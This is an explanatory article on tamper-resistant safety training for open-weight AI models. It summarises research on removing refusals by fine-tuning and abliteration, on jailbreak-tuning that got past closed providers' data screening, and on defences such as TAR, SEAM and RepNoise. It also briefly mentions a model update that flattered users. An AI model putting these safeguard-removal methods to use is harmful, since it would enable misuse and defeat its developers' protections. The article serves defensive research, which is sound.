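# Tamper-resistant safety training and the displacement of AI misuse

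## What is tamper-resistant safety training, and how could it displace misuse?

Tamper-resistant safety training is a group of methods for building safeguards that keep working after someone retrains or edits an AI model. Researchers develop these methods mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Outside researchers can study these models, and organisations with sensitive records can run them on their own machines. Companies and universities that can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model can adapt an open-weight one to their needs. But anyone can also remove the developer's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image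 generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A safeguard that resists removal blocks one route to misuse, but someone who cannot get help from that model may turn to another model or a search engine and still cause harm. Criminologists call this displacement. A strong safeguard on one model may therefore prevent a great deal of harm or very little, depending on how much misuse moves elsewhere.

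### Weights and the stages of training

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve the result. The model's knowledge and behavior are stored in the weights rather than written in by engineers, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model.

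Developers first pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

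This order leaves safety training vulnerable. A model gains its knowledge in the expensive stage and its restraint in a much cheaper one, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the knowledge for free and needs to redo only the cheap stage to remove the restraint. The restraint may also be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to put a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can bring them back.

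### Why the safeguard must sit in the weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can screen requests and responses, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty update. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month and whose release the company could not have reversed.

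The outer protections do not carry over to a published model. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the weights, so whoever runs the weights can remove it. Casper and colleagues think filters can be very valuable to release with an open model, but they call them "trivial" for users to disable. An honest business will probably keep the filter, but a misuser will delete it.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall their copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers,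 but anyone who saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. A corrected version helps only where users choose to install it. The developer also cannot see who is running the model or why, so it may never learn of the abuse.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against harmful retraining by when they act. Defences that act during a customer's fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, need a provider in charge of the process, and an open-weight model has none. That leaves only defences trained into the weights before release, which are present in every copy.

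### Refusing, not knowing, and tampering

Hossain and colleagues distinguish refusal-based safeguards, where a model has dangerous knowledge but declines to share it, from ignorance-based safeguards, where the model lacks the knowledge. Ordinary safety fine-tuning aims for refusal. Developers can aim for ignorance by leaving hazardous text out of the data a model first learns from, called data filtering, or by trying to erase the knowledge later, called unlearning.

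An attacker can defeat a model's refusals by changing only its behaviour, because the model already has the knowledge. If the model is ignorant instead, the attacker has to find the knowledge and add it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on data from which they had removed text on hazardous biology, and found that these models could still use such information when a user or a search tool supplied it. Ignorance therefore gives more protection against a misuser who starts with nothing than against one who already has the right textbook and wants help applying it.

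Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues review evidence that it can work for whole fields of science or engineering but does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. This is presumably because insulting people takes no specialist knowledge.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activity to remove a safeguard. Researchers have mostly studied the fine-tuning attack, which is further training, usually on a small set of harmful examples. Refusal suppression, often called abliteration, weakens refusal by editing the model's internals and involves no further training. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded so as to get round a refusal, and it leaves the model as it was. (The word has a second meaning in the literature. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" for secret interference with a system during its development,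 such as planting hidden code, which is a different problem.)

An attacker wants a model that is both willing and able to help with harmful tasks. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they allowed a loss of no more than a tenth on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

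Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering difficult enough. A natural measure of tamper resistance is therefore the money, time and skill someone needs to undo the safeguards. For the largest models, this includes the hardware and expertise needed to run and retrain them at all, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also note that anyone who succeeds can share the altered model, so a single act of tampering may serve many people who could not have done it themselves.

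### Displacement, substitutes and net effect

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a US Justice Department guide for police, defines crime displacement as the relocation of crime because of efforts to prevent it. Offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or kind of crime. For AI, displacement can be defined more narrowly as misusers moving to another product, model or method after a safeguard blocks the first. Whatever they move to is a substitute.

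A measure can be useful even if it displaces some harm. Guerette imagines a police project that leads to 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more in a neighbouring one, for a net reduction of 50. Similarly, the net effect of an AI safeguard is the harm it prevents minus the harm that reappears through substitutes.

Counting incidents is enough only when they are equally harmful. If each of the 50 displaced crimes did three times the damage of a prevented one, the net benefit would be 100 − 150 = −50, and the project would have made matters worse. Guerette calls this malign displacement. Displacement is benign when the displaced offences are milder or fewer than the original ones.

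People debating open-weight models already use a version of this reasoning when they discuss marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and technologies pose. If equally capable models without safeguards are already in circulation, releasing another adds little risk, so putting a safeguard on it removes little. Bengio and colleagues warn that a long series of releases can still raise total risk substantially, even if each looks acceptable compared with the one before.

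### Four responses of a blocked misuser

Someone who asks a model for harmful help and is refused may give up, in which case the safeguard has prevented the harm without displacing it. Guerette gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. Many people who would misuse AI may do the same, and Bengio and colleagues expect many users to have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard.

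A more determined person may break the safeguard by tampering with the model or by downloading an uncensored variant, a published copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this harder.

A misuser can also switch to another model, such as an older open-weight model, one from a less careful developer, or a closed model that can be jailbroken. How much the misuser loses depends on how much worse the substitute is. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. On that estimate, someone refused by the best closed model would lose at most a year of progress by switching to a leading open-weight model, and switching between leading open-weight models may well involve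 a smaller loss. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) raises the possibility that guarded and unguarded models have complementary strengths, in which case a misuser might gain most from using both.

Finally, the misuser can do without AI and rely on books, a search engine, ordinary software or a knowledgeable accomplice. Researchers estimate how much worse the misuser would do this way through uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help, for instance with internet access alone. If the uplift is small, a safeguard on the model makes little difference even if it never fails.

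As long as a refusal is easy to remove, determined misusers have no need to go elsewhere, so there is little displacement. Displacement becomes a serious possibility as the safeguard gets stronger, because the people who would have broken it must then give up, switch models or manage without one. Their motives will affect their choice. Guerette expects opportunists to stop and committed offenders to look for another way, especially when a similar opportunity is close at hand. People with an internet connection can usually find another model easily.

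The best-studied case of a product made tamper-resistant while substitutes remained is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that many people crushed to snort or inject. In August 2010 its manufacturer introduced an abuse-deterrent formulation. The published *Protocol* for a later study of overdoses describes the goal as a pill that was difficult to crush, cut, break or liquefy. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that heroin deaths then rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

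For AI models, as for the pill, we need to know whether the safeguard holds when capable people try to remove it, and whether total harm falls once misusers have responded. Researchers can test the first in a laboratory, one model at a time. The second requires different evidence, because it depends on what people do outside the laboratory and on every other model and method within their reach.

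## How easily can ordinary safety training be removed from an open model?

Attackers can remove ordinary safety training within hours from most of the open-weight models researchers have tested, usually for less than $200 and sometimes for less than a dollar. Training the model on a few harmful examples is often enough, because the attacker only has to undo a shallow tendency to refuse.

### Why a little training undoes so much

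A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Models with safety training tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a small chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its replies to open with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, someone who begins by refusing rarely goes on to help, and the base model had already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

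Real safety training seems to take this shortcut. At each position in a set of harmful answers, Qi and colleagues measured how much the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so once an answer has started harmfully, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. They attribute this to the training examples, because people don't write model answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that further training could penalise.

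A fine-tuning attack therefore has little to change. When the team trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights, and the first few tokens changed most. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it relies on the 2024 paper for that claim.

Refusal is also easy to find inside a model. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction that largely controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one model that refused to list the health benefits of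 yoga. Erasing it made them answer most harmful requests.

The team could make the erasure permanent by editing the weights, which suppresses refusals without needing examples of harmful answers. Doing this to a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5. In the largest model of each of the five families they tested, scores for general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because that test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

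Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction but doesn't suggest that refusal is harder to remove. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing a dangerous request or declining one that lacks necessary information. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. The model still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities, but those refusals would not hinder someone trying to misuse it.

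*Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If tampering works the same way, the attacker only has to disconnect that representation from the refusal, without changing what the model represents as harmful.

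### The first attacks, in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, three teams reported fine-tuning attacks on the safety training of well-known models of the time. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covered eight open chat models from five organisations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) covered a small Llama 2 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covered the largest Llama 2 model, which was the most capable open-weight model at its release.

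| Attack | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Harmful compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 100 | One hour on one GPU | 0% → 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 10 | Not stated | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | Not published | Under $200 | 5% → 99% |

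The percentages are only roughly comparable because each team used its own test. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness grade, so their figures probably understate how often the models complied. With 100 examples instead of 10, their Llama model gave such answers 80.0% of the time.

The attacks also generalised. Yang and colleagues trained their models on single exchanges in English, but the models then answered harmful questions in Chinese and French, and questions about kinds of harm absent from the training examples. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the Llama 2 models safe. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about crime in general, so the attack must have removed a restriction on help the model could already give. The attacks hardly reduced general ability. Lermen and colleagues' altered model scored 63% on a broad test of knowledge, against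 62% for the original.

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, and the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. A company that adapts a model for customer service could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

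By July 2024, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from a newer 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

### Larger models and a wider gap

An attack on refusals is more worrying when the model has more dangerous knowledge to release. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this for FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested what each model knew with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, and its willingness to help with openly dangerous requests. They then multiplied the two:

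effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference between its scores before and after someone removes the safeguards. For example, a model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. If an attack raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.81, so the gap is about 0.77. For a model with 55% accuracy, the same change in compliance produces a gap of about 0.50.

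The team found similar accuracies on biology questions for the largest and smallest Llama 3 models, which have 405 billion and 1 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed accuracy. In both families, the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer that tests only the version it releases will not see the danger growing. When the paper appeared, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

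Fine-tuning generally lowered the quality scores of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Refusal suppression caused almost no such loss, which makes it the more attractive method for someone who wants to misuse a model and still have it work well.

The multiplication assumes that a model answers real weapons questions as well as harmless ones about similar science. If it is worse at the real questions, the multiplication overstates the danger. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the exact numbers, since larger models know more and the attack doesn't remove that knowledge.

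### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains and runs a private version. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They trained each model to be unusually susceptible to a particular jailbreak. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took from one and a half to four hours.

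The researchers scored replies from 0 for useless to 1 for most useful to someone planning harm. The most effective version of the attack brought every model close to 1, while the strongest jailbreak prompts they tried without fine-tuning stayed below 0.6. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude both screened customers' training data, but the attacks got past both. Google's service did not screen the data. General knowledge scores held steady in three of the four OpenAI models they checked and fell in the fourth.

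A high harmfulness score doesn't always mean that the attacked model is useful. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on the same project, describes an attack that scored over 93% for harmfulness on an open-weight DeepSeek reasoning model. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that its replies were much worse. They chose a different version of the attack, which scored over 80% and usually kept the answers detailed. Even then, the scoring could not show whether the instructions were correct.

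If an open model refuses someone, they might be able to use a fine-tuned closed model instead, often a more capable one. But the company can still screen the closed model's answers. According to the interim report, a simple filter would have stopped the attacks the team used on closed models, though perhaps not more sophisticated ones. These experiments date from 2025, and the companies may have tightened their services since.

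### Restoring compliance and adding capability

Besides getting a model to comply with harmful requests again, a well-funded attacker might try to make it better at causing harm. OpenAI tested both possibilities before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own methods.

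The model's refusals were easy to remove. Extra training that rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% and preserved its score on a test of advanced science.

Adding capability was harder than removing refusals. In biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so new biological skill probably accounts for little of it.

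Cybersecurity is a cleaner test because the original model never refused the team's hacking exercises, so further training could not raise its score by removing refusals. The training raised its score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model the team tested scored zero unless it received hints. The model often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking exercises did little to fix these problems.

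The team then compared the altered model with others. OpenAI's closed o3 model, tested on biology in a version without refusals, did better on almost all of OpenAI's own tests. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average, and the altered gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

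OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the findings contributed to its decision to release it. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. However, they did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do if misused, which would make OpenAI's model look more dangerous by comparison.

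OpenAI had also mildly filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, roughly halving the text from several biology-related data sets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, so we can infer little about stricter filtering from this result.

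On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. If the other models' refusals were easy to remove, even an unbreakable safeguard on gpt-oss would have done little to reduce marginal risk in 2025.

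## How do the methods for resisting removal work?

Researchers have tried six main ways of making a safeguard survive an attack. Three alter a finished model so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or damages the model. Two are used during pretraining to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights. The last trains the model to answer wrongly if attackers remove its refusals. Each team's own results look promising, but outside researchers have since broken several of the methods.

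### What the developer can control

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the text it is given. The gradient of the loss is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If θ stands for the weights, L_harm for the loss on harmful examples and η for the step size, then one step of a fine-tuning attack is

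θ_new = θ − η ∇L_harm(θ)

where ∇L_harm(θ) is the gradient. The attacker picks the examples, the step size and the number of steps. The developer picks only the θ from which the attacker starts.

A model that behaves well when released may still be easy to train in a forbidden skill. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed two models that give identical answers but learn a forbidden skill at different speeds, because their gradients differ. They also applied four existing unlearning methods to a small model and then trained it on new facts from the forbidden subject. One method had lowered a score for reproducing such facts to 0.032, but the training raised it to 0.257.

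*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a good defence. It should force an attacker to do more training than they have the resources for, preserve the model's ordinary abilities, work against harmful examples that the developer never saw, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. These conditions can conflict. For example, filling the weights with random numbers would stop any attacker but would also destroy the model's ordinary abilities.

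### Training against simulated attacks

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed rehearsing the attack while training the model. They wanted a model that would be no better a starting point for a harmful task than an untrained network, so that an attacker would gain nothing by downloading it. For an attacker with n examples, they measured

advantage = best score starting from θ − best score starting from random weights

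and aimed for zero or less.

Their method uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the harmful task. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original model so that copies trained this way end up bad at the harmful task, while the original stays good at a desired task.

The experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies in which all pronouns had been made neutral. The model had to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. Even an attacker with 50 attempts at finding good training settings did only about as well as one starting from random weights. An older technique, which strips out information about gender without simulating any attack, made no difference. Simulating attacks of just 16 training steps protected the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.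 But the experiment tested resistance to only one narrow task, and the developer had to know in advance which task to block and have examples of it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to a modern chat model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts by installing an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. On its own this safeguard is easy to undo. The second stage strengthens it by looking for weights that

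minimise λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The retain loss, L_retain, is low when the released model still predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

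Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attack's final result would take far too much computing, so the method uses an approximation. It calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that same change to the original.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same with Llama 3, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but it quickly fell again. They got better results by maximising entropy, which means making the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text as close as possible to uniform guessing. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a different loss, which rewards an attacked copy for still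 preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

### A worked example of the TAR loop

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show how the loop works. Suppose the model is best at ordinary tasks when w = 1 and best at harmful ones when w = 0:

L_ordinary = ½(w − 1)²  and  L_harm = ½w²

The gradient of the harmful loss is w, so an attacker with a step size of 0.5 halves w at every step. Two steps take w from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, most of the way to the harmful optimum at w = 0.

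The developer simulates this two-step attack on a copy. To keep the arithmetic simple, let L_TR be the negative of the harmful loss, λ_TR be 2, and both λ_retain and the developer's step size be 1. Twice the gradient of the harmful loss at the attacked copy pushes the original w up, and the ordinary loss pulls it back by w − 1.

| Round | Released w | Copy after the attack | Push up | Pull back | New w |
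|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At w = 2 the push and the pull cancel out. The same attack now leaves the model at 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the harmful loss after the attack is four times as high (0.125 instead of 0.031). This resistance reduces the model's ordinary ability, raising L_ordinary from 0 to 0.5. A third attack step still brings the model to 0.25.

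A developer with billions of weights to adjust can do better than this, because training can search for a region where the harmful loss stays high wherever the attacker is likely to go. Tamirisa and colleagues seem to have found such a region. In one 1,000-step attack on their model, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed high to the end, although the rehearsals had lasted only 64 steps.

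### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. They attacked each model in 24 or 26 ways, usually with 500 training steps, and compared TAR with four other methods of removing knowledge.

| Subject | Score with no defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
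|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The defence withstood attacks far better than its rivals, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model meant for use. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 seems a better compromise. At that setting, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on biosecurity after attacks, so it kept most of the protection with well under half the loss of general knowledge.

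TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate was 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%), and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The protection also depends on which attacks the developer anticipates. One two-stage attack raised the biosecurity score of an earlier version to 58.7%. When the team added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the score fell to 29.7%. Attacks that train only a small set of added weights still worked better than most. The team later found that a software fault had made some test attacks too similar to the rehearsals. After they fixed it, the defence held consistently for 500 steps but became unpredictable by 1,000.

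Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Training on economics raised its score in that subject by 5 points and restored little hazardous knowledge. But a user whose data happens to include hazardous material may end up with a model that performs badly at everything, because attacks that fail against TAR tend to damage the model's general ability.

TAR is designed to resist attackers who have the model's weights and fine-tune them, but who won't spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since someone with that much money could train their own model. It isn't meant to stop jailbreaks.

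### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), is meant to stop attackers from getting a model that is both harmful and competent. It adjusts the model's weights so that each training step towards harmful behaviour also reduces general competence.

It does this by controlling the angle between two gradients. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_benign the gradient on harmless ones. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a small step to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by roughly

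−η × ‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_benign‖ × cos(g_harm, g_benign)

where the double bars mean the length of a gradient. If the cosine is positive, the attack improves the model's ordinary performance slightly. If it is negative, every step does harm, and the harm builds up.

The full objective adds two more terms:

minimise L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_harm, g_benign)

L_unlearn makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The attacker then needs more steps to restore them, and each step does more damage. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the rest of the training from ruining the model. The cosine is computed from gradients, so minimising it exactly would mean calculating how every gradient changes with every weight. Wang and colleagues estimate these changes by comparing gradients at two nearby points.

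The main tests of SEAM used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The defence lowered the model's average score on four ordinary tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. Weak attacks left it mostly harmless. The strongest attacks pushed its average score on the ordinary tests below 30%, close to guessing on some of them, and made its answers to harmful questions uninformative. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

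Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its ordinary score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main series met both conditions. In a separate test, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with the others. The weakest attack then produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an ordinary score of 49.7%, which narrowly met their definition of compromised, although the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1%.

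SEAM assumes that the attacker has full access to the weights but uses fairly ordinary fine-tuning. The paper tests some attacks that also train on harmless examples to preserve the model's abilities, but leaves stronger versions to future work. Destroying the model is also only a small setback for the attacker, who loses some computing time and can then download another copy and try a gentler attack.

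Li and colleagues take a related approach, but try to make harmful training have no effect instead of doing damage. Many of the units in a neural network stop responding when their input is negative enough, and almost no gradient then passes through them. The team trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to see which units change, then pushes those units in the original model into the unresponsive range for that material. In a preliminary experiment, they blocked learning through the most affected 10% of channels in each layer. This reduced the gains from an attacker's training by about 24%, so most of the learning still happened through other parts of the network.

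### Disrupting harmful representations

The methods described so far change how a model responds to training. Rosati and colleagues instead try to remove the representations of harmful text that an attacker's training would build on. Representations are the patterns of internal activity that a model produces from text, and each layer works on the patterns from the layer before. Ordinary safety training seems to leave the representations of harmful text largely intact.

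Their method, RepNoise, minimises

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harm

The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The middle term, which the developer applies at every layer, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. Lowering it makes the representations carry less information about the text that produced them. The last term makes the model bad at predicting harmful answers.

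Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on a small Llama 2 chat model, scoring harmfulness from 0 to 1. An attack with 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to as much as 0.74, but the RepNoise model's score reached at most 0.13. Extra safety training in place of RepNoise gave no protection. RepNoise lowered scores on ordinary tests by no more than 2 points. The model could still learn harmless tasks, although after one it became somewhat easier to attack.

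RepNoise's protection appears to depend on how deep its changes go in the model. When RepNoise was applied to all but the first ten layers, a modest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73, about the level a strong attack produces in an undefended model. Without the noise term, most of the change was in the last layers and the protection was weak. This fits the evidence that ordinary safety training is shallow.

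RepNoise relies on the attacker's examples resembling the developer's. It held up when the team attacked with kinds of harm they had left out of the defence, as long as the examples came from the same collection. A different collection of harmful questions could break it, which is a serious weakness because real attackers choose their own examples. More data or more aggressive training could also break it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that other defences of this generation also weaken as the share of harmful data rises, and suggests that they may share a limit.

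### Data filtering

Data filtering leaves the ordinary training objective alone and changes only the text. If D is all the available text and F is the part that a filter flags as hazardous, the developer minimises

average prediction loss on D without F

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword filter first flagged every document that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small language model could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, which was about 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage.

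Measuring ignorance was difficult because a model can get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the biology. On the standard set of biology questions, always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

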